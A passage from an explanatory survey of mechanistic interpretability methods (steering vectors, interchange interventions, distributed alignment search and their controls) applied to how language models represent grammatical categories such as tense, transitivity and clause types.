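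When the models could write any sentence, the best settings produced the desired tense without degenerate text 94 percent of the time in Llama and 96 percent in Qwen. For aspect, the rates were 66 percent in Llama and 51 percent in Qwen. When the prompt asked the model to repeat or convert a given sentence, success rates ranged from 18 to 73 percent.

Steering often changed the topic too. In one example, Llama wrote about the sun setting over the ocean without steering, but about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense. The specificity measure didn't capture such changes because it covered only whether steering tense left aspect unchanged, and vice versa. A single edit just before the verb caused fewer unwanted changes, turning "It is snowing" into "It was snowing".

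These results show control over verb forms, but Klerings and colleagues did not test which words the new tense combines with. One test would be to compare the probabilities of "yesterday" and "tomorrow" after the same verb and check whether an edit from past to future swaps them.

### Types in program code

In programming languages, types explicitly govern how values can be combined. In Python, for example, adding a piece of text (type "str") to a whole number (type "int") causes an error. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) studied how two versions of StarCoderBase, a language model trained on code, filled in missing type labels in Python and TypeScript programs.

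They began with programs for which the model predicted the right type, then made changes that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a variable, until it predicted a wrong one. In one program, renaming "config" to "__tmp0" made the model replace "dict", the type of a lookup table, with a type it had made up. For each pair of programs, they subtracted the activation for the altered program from the activation for the original, at the last token before the prediction. The average of these differences was the steering vector. They added it in five neighbouring layers while the model processed altered programs they hadn't used to build it.

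The model got all of these programs wrong without steering. The table shows how often the smaller version, which has a billion parameters, got them right with steering.

| What the researchers had changed | Python: steering (%) | Python: random vector (%) | TypeScript: steering (%) | TypeScript: random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of types | 90 | 10 | 75 | 11 |
| Other type labels removed | 48 | 20 | 41 | 31 |
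| Names of variables | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 |
| All three | 36 | 16 | 51 | 11 |

The vectors also worked across languages. For programs with renamed types, a vector built from TypeScript corrected 85 percent of the Python errors, and one built from Python corrected 77 percent of the TypeScript errors, slightly more than TypeScript's own vector. For programs with all three kinds of change, the transferred vectors corrected fewer errors, 27 and 34 percent.

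The same vector restored "str" in one program and "dict" in another, so it can't stand for either type, though it might look like a category that the two languages share. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that it steers the model back to the task of predicting types, which the altered names had obscured. The experiment therefore shifts an output towards the right answer without changing one type into another. To test whether a type governs how the model combines words, a researcher would have to change the model's representation of the variable "x" from "str" to "int" and see whether the model then continued "x +" with a number instead of text.

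### A graded preference between two patterns

Many grammatical facts about verbs are matters of degree. "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her" are both acceptable, and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one pattern. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, edited this verb bias in Llama models. They expressed the bias as a number between 0 and 1, with higher values for verbs that favour the pattern with "to".

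Their experiment relies on priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence pattern one has just encountered. For each of 22 verbs, they gave the model several sentences with that verb in one pattern and averaged its activations at the verb of the last sentence. They then added this average to the activations at a different verb in a new sentence with no context. From layer 15 of Llama-2-13B onwards, adding averages from "to" sentences made the "to" pattern more likely for every verb, and adding averages from the other pattern made it less likely.

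To edit the bias, they fitted a regression that predicts it from a compressed version of these vectors. They then moved each vector by the shortest distance that made the regression predict a chosen value:

Δz = (new prediction − old prediction) × β / ‖β‖²,

where β is the direction along which the prediction rises. For verbs left out of the fitting, the predicted order matched the true order well in the middle and later layers, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

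With unedited vectors, verbs that favoured "to" pushed the new sentence further towards "to". When Zhou and colleagues changed every bias b to 1 − b, this relation reversed. When they gave all the verbs the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. The edit has a graded and predictable effect, but it doesn't meet the two-column prediction. A direction that made "to" sentences more likely, whatever the verb, would give the same results, since changing b to 1 − b would make the vectors that had pushed furthest towards "to" push least. Zhou and colleagues also measured the preference of a different verb from the one whose bias they edited.

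Another result in the study makes it harder to say what counts as a model using information. When Llama reads an actual priming sentence, a surprising one has a stronger effect, such as a "to" sentence with a verb that usually avoids "to". With the steering vectors, surprising sentences had a weaker effect. To check whether the vectors lacked the necessary information, Zhou and colleagues looked for an error signal equal to the verb's bias minus 1 for a "to" sentence, or minus 0 for the other pattern. They could predict this signal from the vectors, and editing it from layer 15 onwards changed the model's preferences roughly as a theory of learning from errors predicts. Yet adding the unedited vectors did not make surprising sentences more effective.

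So the error signal was present, and editing it changed the output, but the model's later processing did not use the signal as predicted when it received the ordinary vector. This may be partly because the signal depends heavily on the priming sentence's pattern, so editing the signal partly edits the pattern. Zhou and colleagues also took vectors only from the verb's position, and vectors from later in the sentence might behave differently. Similarly, a successful edit to a category can show what a model would do with a changed activation without showing that the model relies on the same information in ordinary text.

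## Swapping activations between matched sentences

An interchange intervention copies an activation, or part of one, from a source sentence into a base sentence, as in the Eiffel Tower example. By contrast, reflecting an activation or adding a steering vector to it may create a vector that the model would never produce by itself. After the swap, the output should match the prediction of a rule that the researcher stated beforehand, such as "a comma can close the clause only if the verb has the objects it needs".

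### Comparing the model with a rule

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two, store their sum at one location, and then add the third. To test this, they run the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6, and copy the activation at that location from the source run into the base run. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should compute 4 + 5 + 3 and output 12. An output of 9 would suggest that the location holds only the first number, and 15 that it holds the total.

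For verbs, the stored result is the category. If the base is "After the politician rejected" and the source is "After the politician arrived", copying the category from the source into the base should make a comma about as likely after "rejected" as it is after "arrived".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model's output matches the rule's output. If the outputs match on 83 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 0.83. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to measure partial success, since a trained network rarely follows a simple rule on every input.

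This number depends heavily on the choice of pairs. When the base and the source have the same category, the rule predicts no change, so even a swap at an irrelevant position matches the prediction. If a researcher paired equal numbers of transitive and intransitive verbs at random, a swap that did nothing would score about 0.50. Geiger and colleagues therefore focused on pairs for which the rule predicts a different output. On an inference task, they could detect a relation between two phrases with probes at nearly every place they examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

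Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the accuracy depends only on the rule's answers, not on how the rule reaches them. A high score therefore can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers. To address this, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used texts for which rival rules give different answers. In these texts, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could reuse the technician's own pronoun, repeat the latest one, or follow the stereotype and choose "he". Even with these texts, a high score did not single out one rule. On one of the three datasets, each rule reached an accuracy between 0.82 and 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B with a subspace trained for that rule.

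### What a whole activation brings with it

The simplest swap replaces the entire activation, which Muratore and Mathis call a rather crude baseline because one activation carries many variables at once. At "arrived", these include the word's identity, meaning and tense as well as its category. Copying all of this into the position of "rejected" in an early layer has nearly the same effect as changing the word in the text. The comma becomes more likely, but the unedited model already puts commas after "arrived". We would expect this outcome whether the model uses a rule about categories or a list of what follows each verb.

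A swap that isolates the category should change what can follow the verb and leave everything else the same. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, scores both effects. After a swap meant to change a city's continent, the model should give a new answer about the continent but the same answer about the language. *RAVEL* averages the two scores and cautions that a perfect result may be impossible, because a model may not keep two attributes fully separate. For the verb, we can test whether everything else stayed the same by checking that the model still continues the text as though the politician had rejected something.

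### Learning a direction for the category

Swapping only part of an activation requires knowing which part to swap. Single neurons are often the wrong choice. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The network computes the values of two neurons and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

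The two neurons' activations are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source (1, 1). If the first neuron represented the first input, copying its activation from the source into the base would change the output to "true", but the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low for "true". The network represents the two inputs separately along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' axes. Swapping the value along the first of these directions gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output becomes "true".

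Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by training. In its one-dimensional form, it changes the base activation b to

b + (s·a − b·a)a,

where s is the source activation and a is a vector of length 1. The products s·a and b·a measure how far each activation extends along a. Suppose that b = (2, 1) comes from "rejected", s = (−2, 1) comes from "arrived", and a = (0.6, 0.8).

1. The base's value along a is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.
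2. The source's value is −2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = −0.4.
3. The difference is −2.4, and multiplying it by a gives (−1.44, −1.92).
4. Adding this to b gives (0.56, −0.92).

The edited vector now has the source's value along a, −0.4. Along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to a, it keeps the base's value of 1.0, not the source's −2.2. If a carries the category and nothing else, the verb has become intransitive and kept its meaning. The result is still not a vector from any real sentence, because the second coordinate was 1 in both runs and is now −0.92.

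DAS starts from a random a, performs the swap on a few pairs, and adjusts a to make the source's next word more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log p(y | b, s),

where y is the word that should follow the source and p is its probability in the base sentence after the swap. Arora and colleagues made 100 such adjustments for each direction they trained. A probe learns its direction from the activations and their labels, but DAS also learns from what the rest of the model does with the edited activation.

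If the training pairs contain many different verbs, one direction has to work for all of them, so it can hold little information specific to a single verb such as "arrived". A larger subspace, where researchers swap several directions at once, can hold more. A variant called Boundless DAS, which Trinley and colleagues used, also learns how many directions to swap.

Geiger, Wu and their coauthors searched their subspaces for smaller parts that carried the identity of a single object or word. In a network trained to compare pairs of objects, they found no part of the subspace for "the first two objects are the same" that carried the identity of the first object. Swaps based on the part their search produced scored 0.51, where guessing would score 0.50. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one word, such as "taxi", implies another, such as "car", a 256-dimensional subspace for this relation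 scored 1.00, but it split into two parts that each carried the identity of one word, with a score of 0.98. A subspace for transitivity might similarly contain the identities of the verbs, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this.

### Where to make the swap

Each direction belongs to one layer and one position, so researchers usually train many. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which studies questions with missing objects, covers 12 layers and six positions, or 72 places in total. Grammar studies that use DAS build their sentences from templates, because every position in the base needs a counterpart in the source. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) had to leave out the embedded verb in German and Dutch because it comes at the end of the clause in those languages.

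Information that affects the output must be present at some position in every layer, but that position can change from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues traced the difference between "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and the same sentence with "The" in place of "No", since only the first can continue with "any". In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the position where swapping activations had the most effect moved to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle ones and to "landed" in the later ones.

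To test whether a verb's category governs what follows, researchers should swap activations at the verb, because a late swap at the last position before the prediction may just copy over the source sentence's answer.

### Scoring swaps in CausalGym

Accuracy records only whether the output matches. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues instead used a log odds-ratio. For each pair, they compare the word that should follow the base with the word that should follow the source:

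log [ (p(base word) / p(source word)) before the swap × (p(source word) / p(base word)) after the swap ].

In their example "As the criminal slept the woman", "was" suits the base and "for" suits a source with "shot". Suppose "was" is 20 times as probable as "for" before the swap and 5 times as probable afterwards. The score is log(20 × 1/5) = log 4, or about 1.4, where 0 would mean no effect. The swap has a clear effect, but "was" is still more probable than "for", so the swap would count as a failure when measured by accuracy. Reporting both measures shows whether a failed swap still moved the output in the right direction.

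Arora and colleagues used the same one-dimensional edit to compare seven ways of choosing the direction. For each method, they took the effect at the best position in each layer and averaged it over layers and tasks. The table gives their results for the largest Pythia model they tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The last column shows each method's effect after they subtracted its effect in the control with arbitrary next words.

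| How the direction was chosen | Effect | Effect minus arbitrary-word control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two clusters found without labels (k-means) | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Class difference rescaled by variation (LDA) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

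DAS had by far the largest effect, but after the subtraction it fell behind the probe and the difference between averages. The subtraction raised the probe's score because the probe's effect on the arbitrary words was often negative. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's output during training.

They also swapped the whole activation. On the transitivity task, in a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, this had an effect of 1.14, compared with 3.53 for swapping only the DAS direction. If swapping that direction only transfers the verb's category, it is hard to explain why it moved the output about three times as far as swapping the whole activation.

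Researchers still use the metric and the edit. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), which studies sentences that restrict where a question word can come from, adds a control trained on the same pairs with flipped labels and trains every direction from five random starting points. Researchers can also compare methods using *MIB* (2025), whose tests score a swap by whether the model's output matches an explicit algorithm's prediction.

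Muratore and Mathis have since removed the need to work out that output for every pair. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how a swap should change them. Their method then pairs sentences at random and takes the expected answers from the model's own probabilities. On *MIB* it performs about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. The rule can also include a condition, so that the output changes to match the source sentence only where the property matters. A rule for transitivity could require the swap to change the probability of a comma after the verb but not the choice between "yesterday" and "tomorrow".

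### Swapping verbs that take clauses

Some verbs combine with a whole clause, and they differ in which kind they accept. English has "see him eat", "expect him to eat" and "think he ate", but not "think him eat". Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, swapped such verbs in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used 1,000 sets of three questions:

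- Bare clause: "What did she see him eat?"
- Infinitival clause: "What did she expect him to eat?"
- Finite clause: "What did she think he ate?"

They measured the effect with a structural probe, a linear map that places words so that the distance between any two approximates the number of steps between them in a grammatical tree. They trained it on ordinary annotated English. In the trees for all three questions, "what" is two steps from the pronoun ("him" or "he"), and the pronoun is one step from the verb ("eat" or "ate"). If the probe recovered only the tree, both distances would stay the same across the three questions.

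In all 13 models, the distance from "what" to the pronoun was larger in the finite question than in the bare one. In most layers of every model, the distance from the pronoun to the lower verb was smaller in the finite question than in the bare one, and larger in the infinitival question. Most of these differences were between 0.1 and 0.5, on distances of about 2 to 3.

Chen and Chin offer one possible explanation for the pattern, based on phases, the units in which Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory builds sentences. A finite clause adds more phase boundaries between "what" and the pronoun, but it also puts the pronoun and the lower verb in the same phase. They assume that sharing a phase brings their activations closer, which is not part of Minimalist theory.

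But the questions also differ in wording. The infinitival one has "to" between the pronoun and the verb, and only the finite one has a verb that agrees with its subject. To rule out these differences as the cause, Chen and Chin kept the text fixed and replaced the first verb's activation in one of the earliest layers with the activation from a matching question. They put activations from "think"-type verbs into infinitival questions and activations from "expect"-type verbs into finite ones. If verb type affects the distances, the first swap should lengthen the distance from "what" to the pronoun and shorten the distance from the pronoun to the lower verb, and the second swap should do the reverse.

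The table shows the changes in distance, with the predicted sign at the top of each column. The last column gives the largest change, in either direction, in a control that swapped two verbs of the same type, such as "think" and "believe".

| Model | "Think" type into infinitival: what–pronoun (+) | "Think" type into infinitival: pronoun–verb (−) | "Expect" type into finite: what–pronoun (−) | "Expect" type into finite: pronoun–verb (+) | Same-type control |
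|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.31 | −0.40 | −0.44 | +0.25 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.19 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.49 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.42 | −0.32 | −0.55 | +0.27 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.22 | −0.37 | −0.41 | +0.49 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.15 | −0.27 | −0.17 | +0.65 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.39 | −0.08 | −0.35 | +0.22 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.46 | −0.45 | −0.60 | +0.25 | 0.03 |
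| Qwen3-14B | +0.31 | −0.42 | −0.34 | +0.39 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.43 | +0.26 | −0.43 | +0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.22 | +0.34 | −0.23 | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.57 | +0.35 | −0.62 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.28 | −0.15 | +0.29 | +0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.20 | −0.41 | +0.20 | +0.26 | 0.07 |

All four changes have the predicted sign in the first eight models. In the next three, the swap works as predicted in only one direction, and in the last two, the distance from "what" to the pronoun changes opposite to the prediction in both directions. If the signs were random and the two directions always mirrored each other, about three of the 13 models would show all four predicted signs. Chen and Chin have no explanation for why particular models fail. They treat a missing effect as uninformative because the text still contains "to" or an agreeing verb, which works against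 the swap.

Each number is the largest significant change among up to three neighbouring layers, which makes the effects look bigger than an average would. The controls followed the same procedure, though, and most of their effects were below 0.1. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the only model whose largest control effect, 0.17, was bigger than one of the changes it should be compared with.

### Why swap verbs of the same type?

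Swapping "think" for "believe" inside the model applies Harris's substitution criterion for categories. The word and part of its meaning change, but the kind of clause it takes stays the same. If this swap had as large an effect as swapping "think" for "expect", the difference between the words would be enough to explain the results.

A random direction is a weaker control here because it doesn't replace one real word's activation with another's. For the comma example, the researcher could copy the activation at "dismissed" to "rejected". Both verbs need an object, so the invented scores should stay near −4 without "the bill" and +3 with it. Copying the activation from "vanished" instead should move them to about +2 and −3.

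The control doesn't rule out two other explanations. One is that the model has memorised how each verb behaves. A whole activation includes anything the model has memorised about "believe", so ruling this out requires learning a direction from some verbs and testing it on others. The other is that the effect comes from meaning, since verbs of the same type tend to be similar in meaning. Chen and Chin's finite group consists of verbs of thinking and saying, such as "know" and "claim", while their infinitival group includes "want" and "allow". Swapping within a group therefore preserves this general meaning as well as the grammar.

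Chen and Chin addressed the second problem with "expect", which accepts both "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The distance from the pronoun to the lower verb was again larger in the infinitival question, in most layers of all 13 models. But swapping the activation at "expect" between the two questions would change nothing, because the models process text from left to right and the activation there is identical in both.

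### Reading the effect through a probe

Chen and Chin's swap shows that the type of the first verb affects how the model represents the words after it, but leaves open whether the model's behaviour depends on those representations. The probe's distances are not an input to the later layers, which might not use whatever makes the distances change. The probe may also be less reliable on activations that mix "think" with "him to eat", because it was trained on ordinary sentences. Chen and Chin cite a comparison of 32 models in which structural probes' accuracy did not predict how well the models distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

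The same swap could be scored by the model's next-word probabilities. After "What did she see him", a verb such as "eat" should be probable, and after "What did she expect him", "to" should be. Replacing the activation at "see" with the one at "expect" should make "to" much more probable after "him". Replacing it with an activation from "watch", which takes the same kind of clause as "see", should leave "to" improbable.

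## Checking that a successful swap has found a category

Suppose a researcher trains a direction, swaps its value from "arrived" into "rejected", and finds that a comma becomes more likely, as a grammar predicts. The direction may still have nothing to do with how the model normally handles transitivity. It was selected because it changes the output, and a space with thousands of dimensions may contain a direction that does this through a mechanism the model never uses on ordinary text.

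### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the network sets the units to x, 0 and x, and then computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃,

which always equals x. All the work is done by h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because its weight is 0. The unit h₂ is dormant: it would affect the output, but it is 0 for every input. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

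| What the swap replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, and the swap spreads that difference over both units, adding 2 to each. The difference therefore comes from h₁ but reaches the output through h₂. Swapping either unit alone would not change the output, yet the result of swapping along this direction looks the same as that of swapping h₃.

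A direction for transitivity could work the same way. It might combine a difference between "arrived" and "rejected" that doesn't affect later layers with a component that makes commas more likely but that neither verb normally activates.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends in "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had traced this prediction to attention heads, the units that make up attention. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing, but DAS still found a direction in it that seemed to carry the signal.

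The table compares this direction with one from the residual stream after the same layer. "Preference removed" is the average reduction in the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. At 100 percent, no preference is left, and above 100 percent the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP: preference removed (%) | MLP: answers changed (%) | Residual stream: preference removed (%) | Residual stream: answers changed (%) |
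|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The last row shows the test that Makelov and colleagues propose. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. They removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and repeated the swap. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, as expected if it worked through a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction passed a similar test.

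In the MLP, swapping along the learned direction also had a far larger effect than swapping the whole activation, which resembles the puzzling transitivity result in CausalGym. But the residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole activation too. Such a gap is a reason to investigate a direction further, but not enough to reject it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject good directions. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the correct direction, but it also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part from h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

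The calculation depends on the vector's length. The swap formula assumes a length of 1, but the remainder has a length of about 0.45. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, applying the formula directly moves the output all the way to 5, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. The test still fails, because the remainder of the misleading direction points the same way and also gives 5. Only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones there. In GPT-2, it did separate the MLP from the residual stream.

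Wu and colleagues also object more generally that activations vary along disconnected dimensions all the time, so a representation that the model really uses will usually extend into them. They therefore reject the word "illusion" and regard the phenomenon as a fact about the geometry of networks. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their small network, since rotating the hidden layer gives the misleading direction the role of h₃. But they reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

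The two teams also interpret the MLP result differently. GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues count a swap that changes 4.2 percent of the answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the preference for that name would be gone, but the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts half of the log-odds matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

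When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, swaps succeeded about 70 percent of the time in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, so the teams agree on where the signal is. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions can do that. Wu and colleagues recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others.

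### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation to translate activations into a new set of variables, swaps some of these variables, and translates the result back. Because the translating function, called an alignment map, is a rotation, DAS can only find information that lies along straight directions. A researcher who suspects that a category has a more complicated form might allow a more flexible map.

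Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this flexibility can make the method worthless. If the map may be any one-to-one function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. They need only fairly weak assumptions, chiefly these:

- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer (input-injectivity).
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it (output-surjectivity).

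The assumptions allow the map to work as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can detect that the base contains "rejected" and the source "arrived", look up the algorithm's output after the swap, and return an activation that makes the later layers produce that output. The map then contains the grammar, much as a large probe can memorise labels that the model doesn't encode.

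Flexible maps reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy on randomly initialised networks in a task about whether pairs of objects are the same. On the Mary and John task, they reached 100 percent in randomly initialised language models, which have learned no English. They also succeeded on the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues found, however, that simpler maps were enough later in training. We may therefore learn more about a model from how complex a map it needs than from the accuracy.

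The dilemma in the title is that some information does seem to be encoded nonlinearly, but there is no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to rotations, but a rotation will miss some categories, such as one that the model encodes differently for each word.

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in asking when a physical system carries out a computation. An early answer was that its states must map onto the computation's states, but a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend a stricter account based on what happens under interventions. But even in their framework, any one-to-one redescription of a network's variables preserves its causal structure. They argue that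 the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

That suggests a practical answer to the theorem, which is to test the map on verbs and constructions that weren't used to fit it. A lookup table built for "rejected" and "arrived" has no entry for "vanished", so it can't predict what a swap will do to that verb. If a fitted map correctly predicts the effects of swaps on new verbs in new constructions, it has captured something about the model.

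### Four controls

Restricting DAS to a rotation reduces the risk that training creates a category the model doesn't use, but doesn't eliminate it. Even a single direction has as many adjustable numbers as the activation has dimensions, often several thousand. Researchers therefore compare a trained direction with controls. The table shows how these controls apply to transitivity.

| Control | How to apply it | Result if the direction carries the category |
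|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Replace the comma and "was" with "dog" and "give" | Little effect |
| Unrelated construction | Apply the direction where the model has to choose "is" or "are" | Little effect |
| New output words | Train on the comma, then measure "the" against "in" | The effect persists |
| Random directions | Swap or add the same amount along many random directions | Little effect |

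Random labels can be used in two ways. CausalGym trains a new direction with arbitrary words as the labels, which measures how large an effect the method can produce when there is no real category to find. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* instead takes a direction trained on real labels and tests whether it also makes "The man beside the car" continue with "run" and "The men beside the car" with "dog". If it does, the direction isn't specific to grammar. *Causal Drawbridges* reports only the difference between a direction's effect and the effect of its control with flipped labels.

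Testing a swap on new output words matters because a direction may control only one kind of answer. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that assigned blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. A small subspace trained to change the colour the model reported did so every time, but never changed the person it chose under the rule. A subspace trained to change the rule's answer did so every time, and also changed the reported colour 32 percent of the time. The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed 49 percent of the rule's answers. Similarly, a direction that changes the probability of a comma after "rejected" could leave the probability of "the" unchanged.

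Random directions are the easiest control to pass, since most of them barely affect anything the model uses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) recommend a stricter comparison with the directions along which activations vary most, which are found without labels. They deleted directions associated with the language of a maths problem. In three of four models, this greatly reduced the accuracy of an existing probe for language, but so did deleting the high-variance directions. Deleting random directions left the probe's accuracy at 100 percent.

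The study also shows how an edit can improve a score for an unintended reason. One deletion raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on problems in eleven languages from 62.8 to 65.8 percent, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8 to 80.6 percent.

### Reporting a margin over a floor

The experiments of Steele and colleagues also show why the result of a control belongs beside the main figure. They studied sentences that open a context other than reality, such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." These contexts, which the linguist Gilles Fauconnier calls mental spaces, include beliefs, memories and hypothetical situations. They asked whether the model has an internal marker for which context a colour belongs to. Such a marker is not a grammatical category, but the test for one would be the same.

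They swapped activations at the mention of the object and counted how often the model switched to the colour from the other context.

| Directions swapped in Qwen2.5-3B | Switched to the other colour (%) |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58.3 |
| One direction, the difference between class averages | 58.3 |
| One trained direction | 88.3 |
| Two trained directions | 96.7 |
| Four trained directions | 100 |

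The difference between averages does no better than a random direction, because a swap of this size leaks the colour along any direction. Without the first row, it would appear to control the colour more often than not. Steele and colleagues call this baseline the leakage floor and count only the margin above it. For one trained direction, the margin is 30 points out of a possible 41.7. Over three runs, the trained direction averaged 96 percent, the difference between averages 59 percent and random directions 56 percent.

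The floor needs careful measurement. In a related test, Steele and colleagues added the difference between averages to the activation instead of swapping it, which switched the colour 48 percent of the time. Twenty random directions of the same length switched it between 16 and 58 percent of the time, with an average of 40. A researcher who had compared the edit with only one random direction could have seen a clear success or a failure, depending on the direction. Steele and colleagues also used the best strength for each random direction, as they had for the real one, because otherwise the real direction would have had more chances to succeed.

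They then applied subspaces trained on one type of context to others and scored the result with a transfer index:

(effect on the new type − random floor) / (effect on the original type − random floor).

If a subspace switches the colour 100 percent of the time for hypothetical situations and 83 percent for beliefs, and a random subspace does so 33 percent of the time, the index is (0.83 − 0.33)/(1.00 − 0.33), or about 0.75. The index averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided beforehand to count 0.7 as a shared mechanism. Individual runs in Qwen and Falcon3 fell on both sides of that threshold, so the conclusion that the mechanism is shared is less secure in those models than the finding that transfer is well above the floor.

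They reply to Sutter and colleagues by citing this transfer, their use of a linear map, and their random baselines. There would be no reason to expect a subspace that merely fitted its training task to work on a different type of context.

### From one construction to another

Many pairs of grammatical constructions look different but should depend on the same property. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses sentences in which the object of a verb appears before the verb. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the filler, and the empty place after "liked" is the gap. The filler determines what can come next, since replacing "who" with "that" gives "I know that the man liked", which still needs an object.

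| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
| Main question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
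| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

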